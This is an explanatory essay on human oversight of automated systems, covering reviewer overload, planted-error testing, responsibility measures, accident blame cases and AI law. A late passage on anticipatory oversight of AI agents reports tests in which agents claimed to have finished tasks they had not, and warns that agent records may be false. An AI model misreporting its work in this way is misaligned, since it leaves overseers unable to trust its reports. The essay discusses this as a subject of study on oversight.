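A supervisor who knows that one call in ten contains a planted error will check more carefully than usual. Planting errors at a realistic rate avoids this but makes the test much longer. If an insurer plants errors in 2% of claims, reviewers have to check 10,000 claims to encounter 200 errors. One reviewer who can properly handle 90 claims a day would need about 111 working days, while ten reviewers would need about 11.

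A short test with many errors is still worth running first because it is easier than the real job. If the supervisor can't catch enough dangers when she is rested and expects them, she probably won't catch enough at four in the morning after a quiet night. If she passes, the port should repeat the test late in a shift, with her usual radio calls and paperwork.

Which errors testers plant matters as much as how many. Testers tend to choose mistakes they can easily imagine, but the machine's worst mistakes may be ones nobody expected. Past accidents and near misses are a better source of test errors, especially cases in which the software gave a wrong answer with high confidence. Even then, the catch rate applies only to errors like those in the test.

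Operators also learn to recognise planted errors. Insurance reviewers may notice that the fake claims have unusual reference numbers or always arrive on Mondays, and then tell their colleagues. If reviewers catch more planted errors, but a careful second review of their finished work finds as many real errors as before, they have probably learned to spot the fake claims. The insurer then needs new test cases and less predictable timing. If reviewers read every claim more carefully because any of them might be a test, that is not a problem.

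Staff should know that the employer plants errors, but not when. The employer shouldn't punish them for single misses, or they will protect themselves by intervening too often.

Planting errors in live work can also cause the harm the test is meant to prevent. If a reviewer approves a planted refusal of a real patient's claim, the patient might lose her treatment. The insurer should use invented patients and block the decision after the review, whatever the reviewer does. The port can send the supervisor a recorded picture from an invented truck, but it should never make a moving truck send a false report. For a coding agent, the tester can display a dangerous command the software will never run.

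Even harmless tests take up the operator's attention. Ten planted calls of half a minute each take five minutes on a quiet night, but in fog they would delay answers to real trucks. The software should withdraw planted calls as soon as a real queue forms. Peak-load tests should therefore be run in a simulator, ideally by replaying a recording of a past surge.

### How much the person contributes

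An operator might also change so few decisions that her presence makes almost no difference. Nir Douer and Joachim Meyer of Tel Aviv University have proposed a way to measure this. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define a person's causal responsibility as the share of the uncertainty in the outcome that the person contributes. For software that proposes a decision and a human who makes it, the formula is:

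responsibility = H(Z|Y) ÷ H(Z)

Y is the software's proposal, Z is the final decision and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(Z) is the uncertainty about the final decision before anyone sees the proposal, and H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. The score is 0 if the reviewer always agrees, because no uncertainty remains, and 1, or 100%, if the proposal gives no clue to the final decision.

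Suppose an insurer's software proposes to pay half of all claims and refuse the other half, and 2% of each kind of proposal are wrong. Before anyone sees the proposal, the uncertainty is one bit. A perfect reviewer overturns exactly the wrong 2%, so the remaining uncertainty is:

−0.02 × log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 × log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

His score is therefore 14%. Other reviewers of the same claims would score as follows:

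| What the reviewer does | Responsibility score | Final decisions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with everything | 0% | 2% |
| Overturns exactly the wrong proposals | 14% | 0% |
| Overturns a random 2% of proposals | 14% | 3.9% |
| Ignores the proposals and tosses a coin | 100% | 50% |
| Reverses every proposal | 0% | 98% |

Under the formula, a human who adds noise also earns a score, because the model measures how far the human's decisions depart from what the software's proposals would predict, not how much good the human does. A reviewer who decides by tossing a coin gets the maximum score. The reviewer who overturns claims at random gets the same score as the perfect one, although he nearly doubles the number of errors.

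Laboratory results are consistent with this. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked people to identify defective items with help from an automatic classifier. The model's predictions correlated strongly with how much participants contributed and how responsible they felt. The main exception was people who were poor at the task but had an accurate classifier. They overestimated their own ability and relied too little on the classifier, so their responsibility scores were higher than they should have been.

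In a further experiment, 30 students used two classifiers that were equally good at telling defective items from intact ones but had different alarm thresholds. The first suited the students' incentives, while the second flagged almost every defective item along with about 65% of the intact ones. The model predicted that human responsibility would be 12% with the first classifier and 73% with the second. An employer could therefore raise its operators' predicted responsibility by choosing software that gives too many false alarms.

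The model also leaves out the factors that matter most for overload. Douer and Meyer state that their first version ignores time and doesn't explicitly consider load or stress. It also assumes that people behave consistently, which they don't if they get tired or start to hurry. An employer could calculate separate scores for quiet and busy periods if people behave consistently within each and there are enough decisions.

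Such a score can't be calculated for a single accident, so *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) adds other measures, including one for how reasonable a person's action was given the information available at the time. To use this measure, an investigator must rate numerically how good or bad each possible outcome would have been.

The original model is most useful for questioning claims about human control. In Douer and Meyer's example of an autonomous weapon, the operator makes the final decision on every target. But if the software is more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from other objects, and both have the same priorities, the operator's responsibility falls below 20%. An employer who sees a very low responsibility score should ask what the operator is there to do. A high score is evidence of good supervision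 only if the catch rate is also good.

### Records to watch during operation

Tests take place only now and then, but ordinary records can show problems in between. Four are especially useful:

- **Waiting times.** The port should count the calls that waited longer than their time budget. An average over the whole month would hide five minutes of fog.
- **Time per decision.** The insurer can compare this with the time a proper review takes, separately for simple and complex claims. If a complex claim contains ten pages of notes and the reviewer closes it in 20 seconds, he hasn't read them.
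- **Override rate against known error rate.** If a careful audit finds that the software gets 2% of claims wrong, and the reviewer overturns only 0.5% of its decisions, he can't be catching more than a quarter of the errors. He may be catching fewer, because some of his overrides may be mistakes. For the same reason, an override rate of 2% doesn't prove that he catches them all.
- **Performance by hour of shift.** A catch rate that falls towards the end of the shift suggests fatigue, if the workload and the errors are similar throughout. With 200 planted errors spread over eight hours, each hour has only 25, and a catch rate of 80% could then really be anything from about 61% to 91%. It is better to compare the two halves of the shift first.

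Because these records leave out dangers that no truck reported, the port should also check samples of recorded video.

### When to shrink or stop the operation

The port should decide before it opens which readings will make it reduce the fleet or stop, because a manager on a busy night can always find a reason to carry on. Either someone on the shift needs the authority to act without asking permission, or the software should impose the limit automatically.

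Stopping is justified when someone could get hurt before anybody fixes the problem. If the machines' safe fallback still limits the harm, it may be enough to run fewer of them. The thresholds below are examples, and each operation would need to choose its own:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| A call about possible danger to a person passes its time budget, and the truck hasn't stopped by itself | Stop all trucks that rely on the same fallback |
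| More than 1% of calls in a week pass their time budget, but the fallback works each time | Run fewer trucks per supervisor |
| The catch rate at peak load is below the minimum in the safety case | Don't operate at that load |
| The supervisor catches five or fewer of the last ten planted errors | Reduce the fleet and run a full test |
| The reviewer overturns fewer than half as many decisions as the software is known to get wrong | Send him fewer claims and check a sample of his approvals |
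| He closes complex claims faster than anyone could read them | Hold those decisions until someone has reviewed them |
| The waiting-time records or the fallback stop working | Stop until they work again |

Small samples will sometimes trigger a response by chance. A supervisor whose true catch rate is 80% will catch five or fewer errors out of ten about 3% of the time. If her true rate has dropped to 50%, the rule will detect it 62% of the time after one set of ten errors and 86% of the time after two. The port loses some work for a few nights after a false alarm, which is reasonable if a missed danger could kill someone.

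The port also needs a rule for restarting the trucks. Before it returns to its old fleet size, it should change whatever caused the problem, and the supervisor should pass a new test at the load she will face. An empty queue isn't enough to justify restarting, because the queue empties when the trucks stop.

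## Assigning responsibility in line with capacity

A port that has tested its supervisor knows roughly how many calls she can answer in time, and the test results also matter after an accident. If a truck hits the mechanic, his family, the police and the port's insurers will want to know who is to blame. The supervisor is the obvious candidate, because she was on duty and had a button that could have stopped the truck.

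### Does the supervisor deserve blame?

People usually deserve blame for harm only if they knew or should have known about the danger and had both the ability and a real opportunity to prevent it. The supervisor knew very little because, although the mechanic was on one of her screens, she was busy with the first three calls. She couldn't handle eleven calls at once, and by the time she could turn to the fourth, the opportunity had passed.

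Accepting the post didn't make the operator any faster, and it doesn't make her responsible in the way that choosing to drink makes a drunk driver responsible for a crash. The driver knew what alcohol does and could have taken a taxi. The operator had only the port's reassuring safety file to go on, and refusing the post might have left her without an income.

The objection works better against operators who knew more or had better options:

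| What happened before the accident | The supervisor's share of the blame |
|---|---|
| She believed the safety file and had never seen a surge | Probably none |
| She warned her manager that she couldn't cope in fog, and he told her to carry on | Little, unless she could safely have stopped the trucks herself |
| She had answered calls too late in earlier fogs and falsified the log | Some, because the port might otherwise have cut the fleet |
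| She saw a forecast of fog at midnight, had the authority to send trucks home and left all forty running | A substantial share, because she had hours to act |
| She was watching a film when the calls came | A share for whatever delay the film caused |

An investigator who looks only at the last ninety seconds would miss most of these differences. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an opportunity to prevent harm at the moment it threatens from an earlier opportunity to take precautions against that type of harm. The supervisor had almost no opportunity to prevent the harm at that moment, while the port had months to take precautions.

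Baum and colleagues also separate blame from "answerability", the obligation to explain and justify what one did. An answerable person may offer a justification to show that she did nothing wrong, or an excuse that admits a fault but shows that blaming her would be unfair. They argue that people who deploy AI agents are answerable for harm within their role even if they were not at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that nobody can answer for harm they had no opportunity to foresee. Kiener replies that taking precautions is a way of responding to the reasons against causing harm, so an earlier opportunity to take them is enough.

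Kiener's reply is convincing about who owes an explanation, but it can't settle who deserves punishment. The distinction may also be hard to maintain in practice, since a supervisor who has to explain herself to an inquiry will probably feel blamed. Compensation is a separate matter because, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note, some forms of civil liability require much less control than criminal guilt. The port could therefore owe the mechanic's family money even if no individual deserved blame.

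### Moral crumple zones

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares operators after accidents to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. A "moral crumple zone" is a person who takes the blame for a system's failure despite having had limited control over it. Unlike a car's crumple zone, it protects the technology at the expense of the human.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the pumps that could have cooled the reactor. Managers had kept the plant running for weeks despite trouble with the clogged pipe that started the accident. Even so, a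 front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* two weeks later read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 was closer to a case of overload. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving two relatively inexperienced pilots to fly the plane amid a series of alarms. One of them raised the nose, and the plane stalled. Its angle then became so steep that the computer treated the reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning came back. The plane hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

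French investigators listed the equipment, training and the crew's responses among the causes, while American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish connects this with a US regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, regardless of how much the software flies it. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) reviews twelve articles on oversight and describes the same mismatch, in which operators keep final responsibility even as their involvement and understanding shrink.

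Douer and Meyer contrast causal responsibility with role responsibility, the duties someone has been given. An employer can increase an operator's role responsibility by rewriting a job description, but her causal responsibility depends on what she can see and do in the time available.

The metaphor of the moral crumple zone has limits, because operators can be partly at fault. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and that the Air France pilots should have had enough time and knowledge to recover. An operator who makes a serious mistake can still receive more than her share of the blame.

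Operators also escape blame in some accidents. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in at least six known cases, and the press blamed the computer instead of the technicians. Elish points out that the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault. If early reports shape blame, then before announcing "operator error" the port should read the call log and ask whether another competent supervisor would have reached the fourth truck in time. If not, dismissing this supervisor won't prevent the next accident.

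### When nobody seems to be responsible

There may also be nobody who can fairly be blamed. Veluwenkamp (2022) describes "responsibility gaps" as situations in which responsibility diminishes because people have handed control to autonomous systems. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that such gaps make autonomous weapons impermissible, because the law of war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for deaths. A gap can also encourage a moral crumple zone, since people may blame the operator when they can find no better candidate.

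Some philosophers deny that responsibility gaps exist. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue similarly that people make a series of decisions before any weapon system is deployed, so a chain of responsibility is always present. Baum and colleagues think the difficulty is more often that many people are responsible than that no one is. They reject the idea that holding the manufacturer more responsible makes the port less so, and hold that both can be fully answerable for the same death.

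Those who deny that learning machines create responsibility gaps have a strong case when it comes to overload. A learning machine may behave in ways that nobody could predict, but a person decided that one supervisor at a port would watch forty trucks. Even so, it's possible that nobody who made those decisions deserves blame. If only the manufacturer knows how many calls one person can answer, and only the port's manager knows the staffing, both owe an explanation and both may have an excuse. The port can prevent this by naming one person who has to know both figures before the trucks start.

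Insurance would help the victim but would not fill the responsibility gap. Veluwenkamp cites a proposal by Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin to treat drivers of self-driving cars as collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. A similar fund for ports would compensate the mechanic, but it would shorten the queue of calls only if ports with too few supervisors had to pay more into it.

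### The Uber crash in Tempe

The best-known dispute over an operator's blame concerns the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal accident investigator, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

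The car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was on its second lap of a test route, travelling at 45 mph. It detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. By the time it determined that a collision was imminent, Uber's braking was not designed to handle the situation and relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking.

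The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking down towards her phone. She looked up about a second before the impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

The NTSB gave the probable cause as the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone had distracted her. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its operators and inadequate measures against complacency. Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's weak oversight of testing were further factors. According to Fortune (2019), Uber had cut its crews from two people to one less than five months before the crash, and the unit running the tests had no standalone safety division or formal safety plan.

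The NTSB doesn't decide who is legally at fault, and the criminal case was narrower than its investigation. In March 2019, an Arizona prosecutor concluded there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber had settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

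Vasquez was inattentive under low demand. She had one car to watch on a familiar route, so halving her workload would have achieved nothing. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. Vasquez therefore had the capacity and opportunity to do better, which makes the case a weaker example of a moral crumple zone than its fame suggests.

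Uber's part in the crash is more relevant to overload. The NTSB called Vasquez's long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, so Uber could have expected some operators to stop watching. Yet Uber removed the second operator and the backup braking, leaving one operator's attention as the last safeguard. A port that gives one person forty trucks without a safe fallback makes the same kind of mistake, because it can foresee that she will not be able to keep up during a surge.

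Vasquez's part is much less comparable to the port supervisor's. Vasquez could have put down her phone, but the supervisor had no similar way to make time for eleven calls. A court that treated the two women alike would be punishing the supervisor for not doing something she couldn't have done.

### Accountability as a motive for care

Those who want to keep the operator accountable argue that people take more care when they expect to answer for the result. If "I was overloaded" became an automatic defence, a careless operator could use it as easily as an honest one. A clear rule that the person on duty is responsible also stops people from assuming that someone else is watching.

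In an experiment reported in *Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), people who were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of automation bias. An employer could reasonably expect accountability to help with a reviewer who has four minutes for each claim but uses only one of them to review it.

Accountability can improve only what the operator can change. A supervisor who fears prosecution still needs about half a minute to understand a call. She may protect herself by stopping every truck or by leaving late answers out of the log, and the port then loses the information it needs to reduce her workload. She should be accountable for her effort, her honesty and her use of the time she has, but threatening her over calls she had no time to answer won't make the port safer.

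### Responsibility for the workload

On another view, the main duty belongs to whoever sets the workload and the staffing. That person can hire a second supervisor or run fewer trucks, and can decide without time pressure and with the test results at hand. This fits the rule from Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability. It also makes the employer bear the consequences of understaffing, which it otherwise leaves to the operator and the mechanic.

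It can be difficult to identify the person responsible for an operator's overload. The finance department sets the budget, a contractor supplies the staff, a manager writes the rota, and the developer changes the software in a way that doubles the number of calls. Each can blame the others. Elish cites Helen Nissenbaum's term for this, "the problem of many hands", which Nissenbaum illustrated with the Therac-25. Moving responsibility from one supervisor to "the organisation" may leave no particular person responsible.

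Senior managers also depend on what supervisors tell them. If supervisors had no responsibility, they would have less reason to report that they were falling behind. The port therefore needs a named director who is responsible for the number of trucks per supervisor, and supervisors should have a duty to report when that number is too high.

### Control before the system acts

Hepworth and colleagues want to replace meaningful human control of military robots with "meaningful human command". They argue that close supervision defeats the purpose of an autonomous machine, especially when speed matters. Armies already delegate without close supervision under "mission command", in which a commander sets out the purpose of an operation, the acceptable risk and the limits, and trusts subordinates to decide how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would extend this to machines that have been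 tested and certified.

In one fictional example, an unmanned vehicle has to carry a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander chooses a partly hidden route and tells the vehicle to report back if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey time. A fallen tree then forces a detour of 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it is in a communications dead zone, and takes the detour without waiting for an answer.

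This may well be the best decision for the soldier. But the commander asked for a report above 5% and didn't say what should happen if the report failed to arrive, so the vehicle decided alone in a situation where the commander had wanted a say. Instructions given in advance cover only the situations the commander has anticipated. Like those for the port's trucks, they need to specify what to do when no response comes.

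Baum and colleagues propose something similar, "anticipatory oversight", for AI agents. Their example is the head of a research group whose agent handles dozens of emails an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having it, and occasional checks on overall patterns would miss too much. She therefore writes down in advance what the agent is for, what it may do, which considerations matter and when it must ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises her instructions. If she finds that it has been declining students' requests for supervision for a week, she has discovered a priority that she never wrote down.

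They distinguish four ways in which this can fail, with different people answerable:

| Failure | Example | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | She never told the agent that students come before journalists | The person who wrote the instructions |
| Translation | The software has no way to represent that priority | The provider |
| Compliance | The agent has the instruction but declines the students anyway | The provider |
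| Inspection | She doesn't read the records, or they are unreadable | She does if she neglected them; the provider does if they are unreadable |

The proposal prevents an approval queue, but inspection can create another queue. If the agent handles 40 emails an hour for eight hours and its user needs 30 seconds to check each one, she would spend two hours and forty minutes a day checking them. Baum and colleagues state that a system fails their standard if it produces more explanations than a person can read, and that employers must treat the time for inspection as non-negotiable.

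Baum and colleagues also admit that written instructions and inspection records could become "oversight theatre", and that records may be false. They cite tests in which agents reported finishing a task when they hadn't. They conclude that people should postpone using a dangerous system that can't yet meet their conditions, which is more demanding than most calls for human oversight.

### Making employers prove that oversight works

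In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments. He argues that people mostly can't perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies therefore give governments a reason to adopt faulty algorithms while shifting responsibility for the results onto the frontline staff who use them.

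Green wants to reverse the burden of proof. Before a public body adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all, and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works. Nobody could count the human reviewer as a safeguard until the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

The best reply is that good evidence may take years to collect, and people could lose a useful protection in the meantime. A reviewer who catches only a third of wrongful refusals still helps those people. Human review can also give people a hearing, which matters to them even if it doesn't improve accuracy. Green's evidence comes mainly from decisions about people, so it may not apply to a control room operator who can stop a truck.

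An employer is not justified in counting an untested reviewer as a safeguard. The employer can keep the reviewer because he helps some people, but still assume he catches no errors when deciding whether the system is safe enough. If the system is safe enough only if he catches 80% of errors, the employer has to show that he does.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider of a high-risk system and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As Baum and colleagues set out, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor it for anomalies, override its output and stop it safely. The measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people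 with the necessary competence and to follow the provider's instructions.

The EU postponed these duties in July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other safety laws cover.

Neither article limits how many systems or cases one person may oversee. The closest provision requires, with some exceptions, that at least two people separately verify a match from certain systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features. This sets a minimum number of reviewers per match, but each reviewer could still have a thousand matches to check in one morning. A lawyer could argue that oversight isn't "effective" if the overseer has no time for it, though the Act doesn't specify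 how much time is enough.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to face decisions based solely on automated processing if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions, some of which include a right to human intervention. The word "meaningful" comes from official guidance on the article, which says that human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An insurer that gives its reviewer 36 seconds for a file that needs four minutes would struggle to meet that standard. Its decisions might then count as solely automated, even though the reviewer signs each one.

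In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score. A company therefore can't always escape the rule on automated decisions by having a person act on the software's output.

Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act allows more such decisions than the old rules did, provided that people can learn about them, contest them and obtain human intervention. It also lets ministers specify what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement. They could use that power to set a minimum review time, but the Act doesn't set one.

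For self-driving cars, the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 comes closest to matching responsibility with ability. It creates the role of "user-in-charge" for a person who is in a position to take control but isn't driving while an approved self-driving feature is on. That person cannot be prosecuted for the way the car drives itself, and the company behind the feature is responsible instead. The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance.

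The immunity ends if he takes control, or if the car asks him to take over and the time allowed runs out. The Act requires this time to be long enough for him to prepare, but doesn't specify a number of seconds. The car must also deal safely with a failure to respond. The government planned to put the whole Act into effect in the second half of 2027.

Neither these laws nor California's new law on remote staff sets a workload limit, so employers have to find the limit themselves. The California law requires an immediate response but does not define "immediately".

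### Dividing the duties at the port

The port could divide the work among the four parties as follows. Each answers for decisions that are within its power:

| Who | Duties before the shift | Duties during the shift | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Measure how often trucks call, including in fog; state how long they can safely wait; provide a safe fallback and a button that stops the whole yard | Warn the port if an update changes any of these | Wrong or missing figures; a fallback that fails |
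| Port, through a named director | Test supervisors at peak load; set the number of trucks per supervisor for each kind of weather; pay for reserves | Make sure that the limits apply automatically | Running more trucks than the tests support |
| Shift manager | Check the forecast and that supervisors are fit and trained | Cut the fleet or call in the reserve before conditions worsen | Overriding a limit; ignoring a supervisor's report |
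| Operator | Report illness, tiredness or missing training | Handle calls carefully; report overload; stop the trucks if she can't keep up | Neglecting calls she had time for; concealing late answers |

Suppose the forecast at 11 p.m. warns of fog from 2 a.m. The director's limit in fog is seven trucks per supervisor, based on a safe wait of one minute. The shift manager has one supervisor at the desk and another in reserve, so he can run 14 trucks. A ship is due to leave at 6 a.m., and he wants to run 25.

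If the same share of trucks calls for help as on the night of the accident, 25 trucks would make about seven calls at once. With two supervisors taking 45 seconds per call, the last truck would wait two and a quarter minutes for a supervisor. With 14 trucks, there would be about four calls, and the last truck would wait 45 seconds. The supervisor can show the manager these figures and refuse to oversee more than seven trucks. The manager may delay the ship or find more supervisors who have passed the test, but he may not put the extra trucks on her screen.

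Blame for an accident would depend on who had departed from this plan. If the manager disabled the limit and ran 25 trucks, he would be the first to be held responsible. If he kept to 14 but the trucks could safely wait only 20 seconds in fog, investigators should turn to the developer who supplied the one-minute figure. If the supervisor had only one call waiting and was looking at her phone, she would deserve much of the blame, but the port would still have to explain why the truck didn't stop by itself.

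The supervisor also needs the right to halt the yard during the shift without asking anyone. She shouldn't have to prove first that she was overloaded, because she wouldn't have time to collect the proof. The port should review each halt afterwards to learn from it, but it shouldn't punish her for an honest one, even if the fog lifts five minutes later. She will be under pressure not to halt the yard, because restarting 14 trucks at four minutes of checks each would take one person 56 minutes. She may also be too busy to notice that she is overloaded, so the trucks still have to stop by themselves when a call goes unanswered for too long.

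With these rights, she can't knowingly accept 25 trucks, say nothing and plead overload afterwards. But this holds only if she can use the rights in practice. If the last supervisor to refuse lost her shifts, silence is a poor sign of consent. The port can check by comparing the nights on which calls waited longer than the limit with the nights on which somebody halted the yard or refused trucks. If calls waited too long on thirty nights and nobody ever halted the yard or refused trucks, the supervisors probably don't believe they are allowed to.
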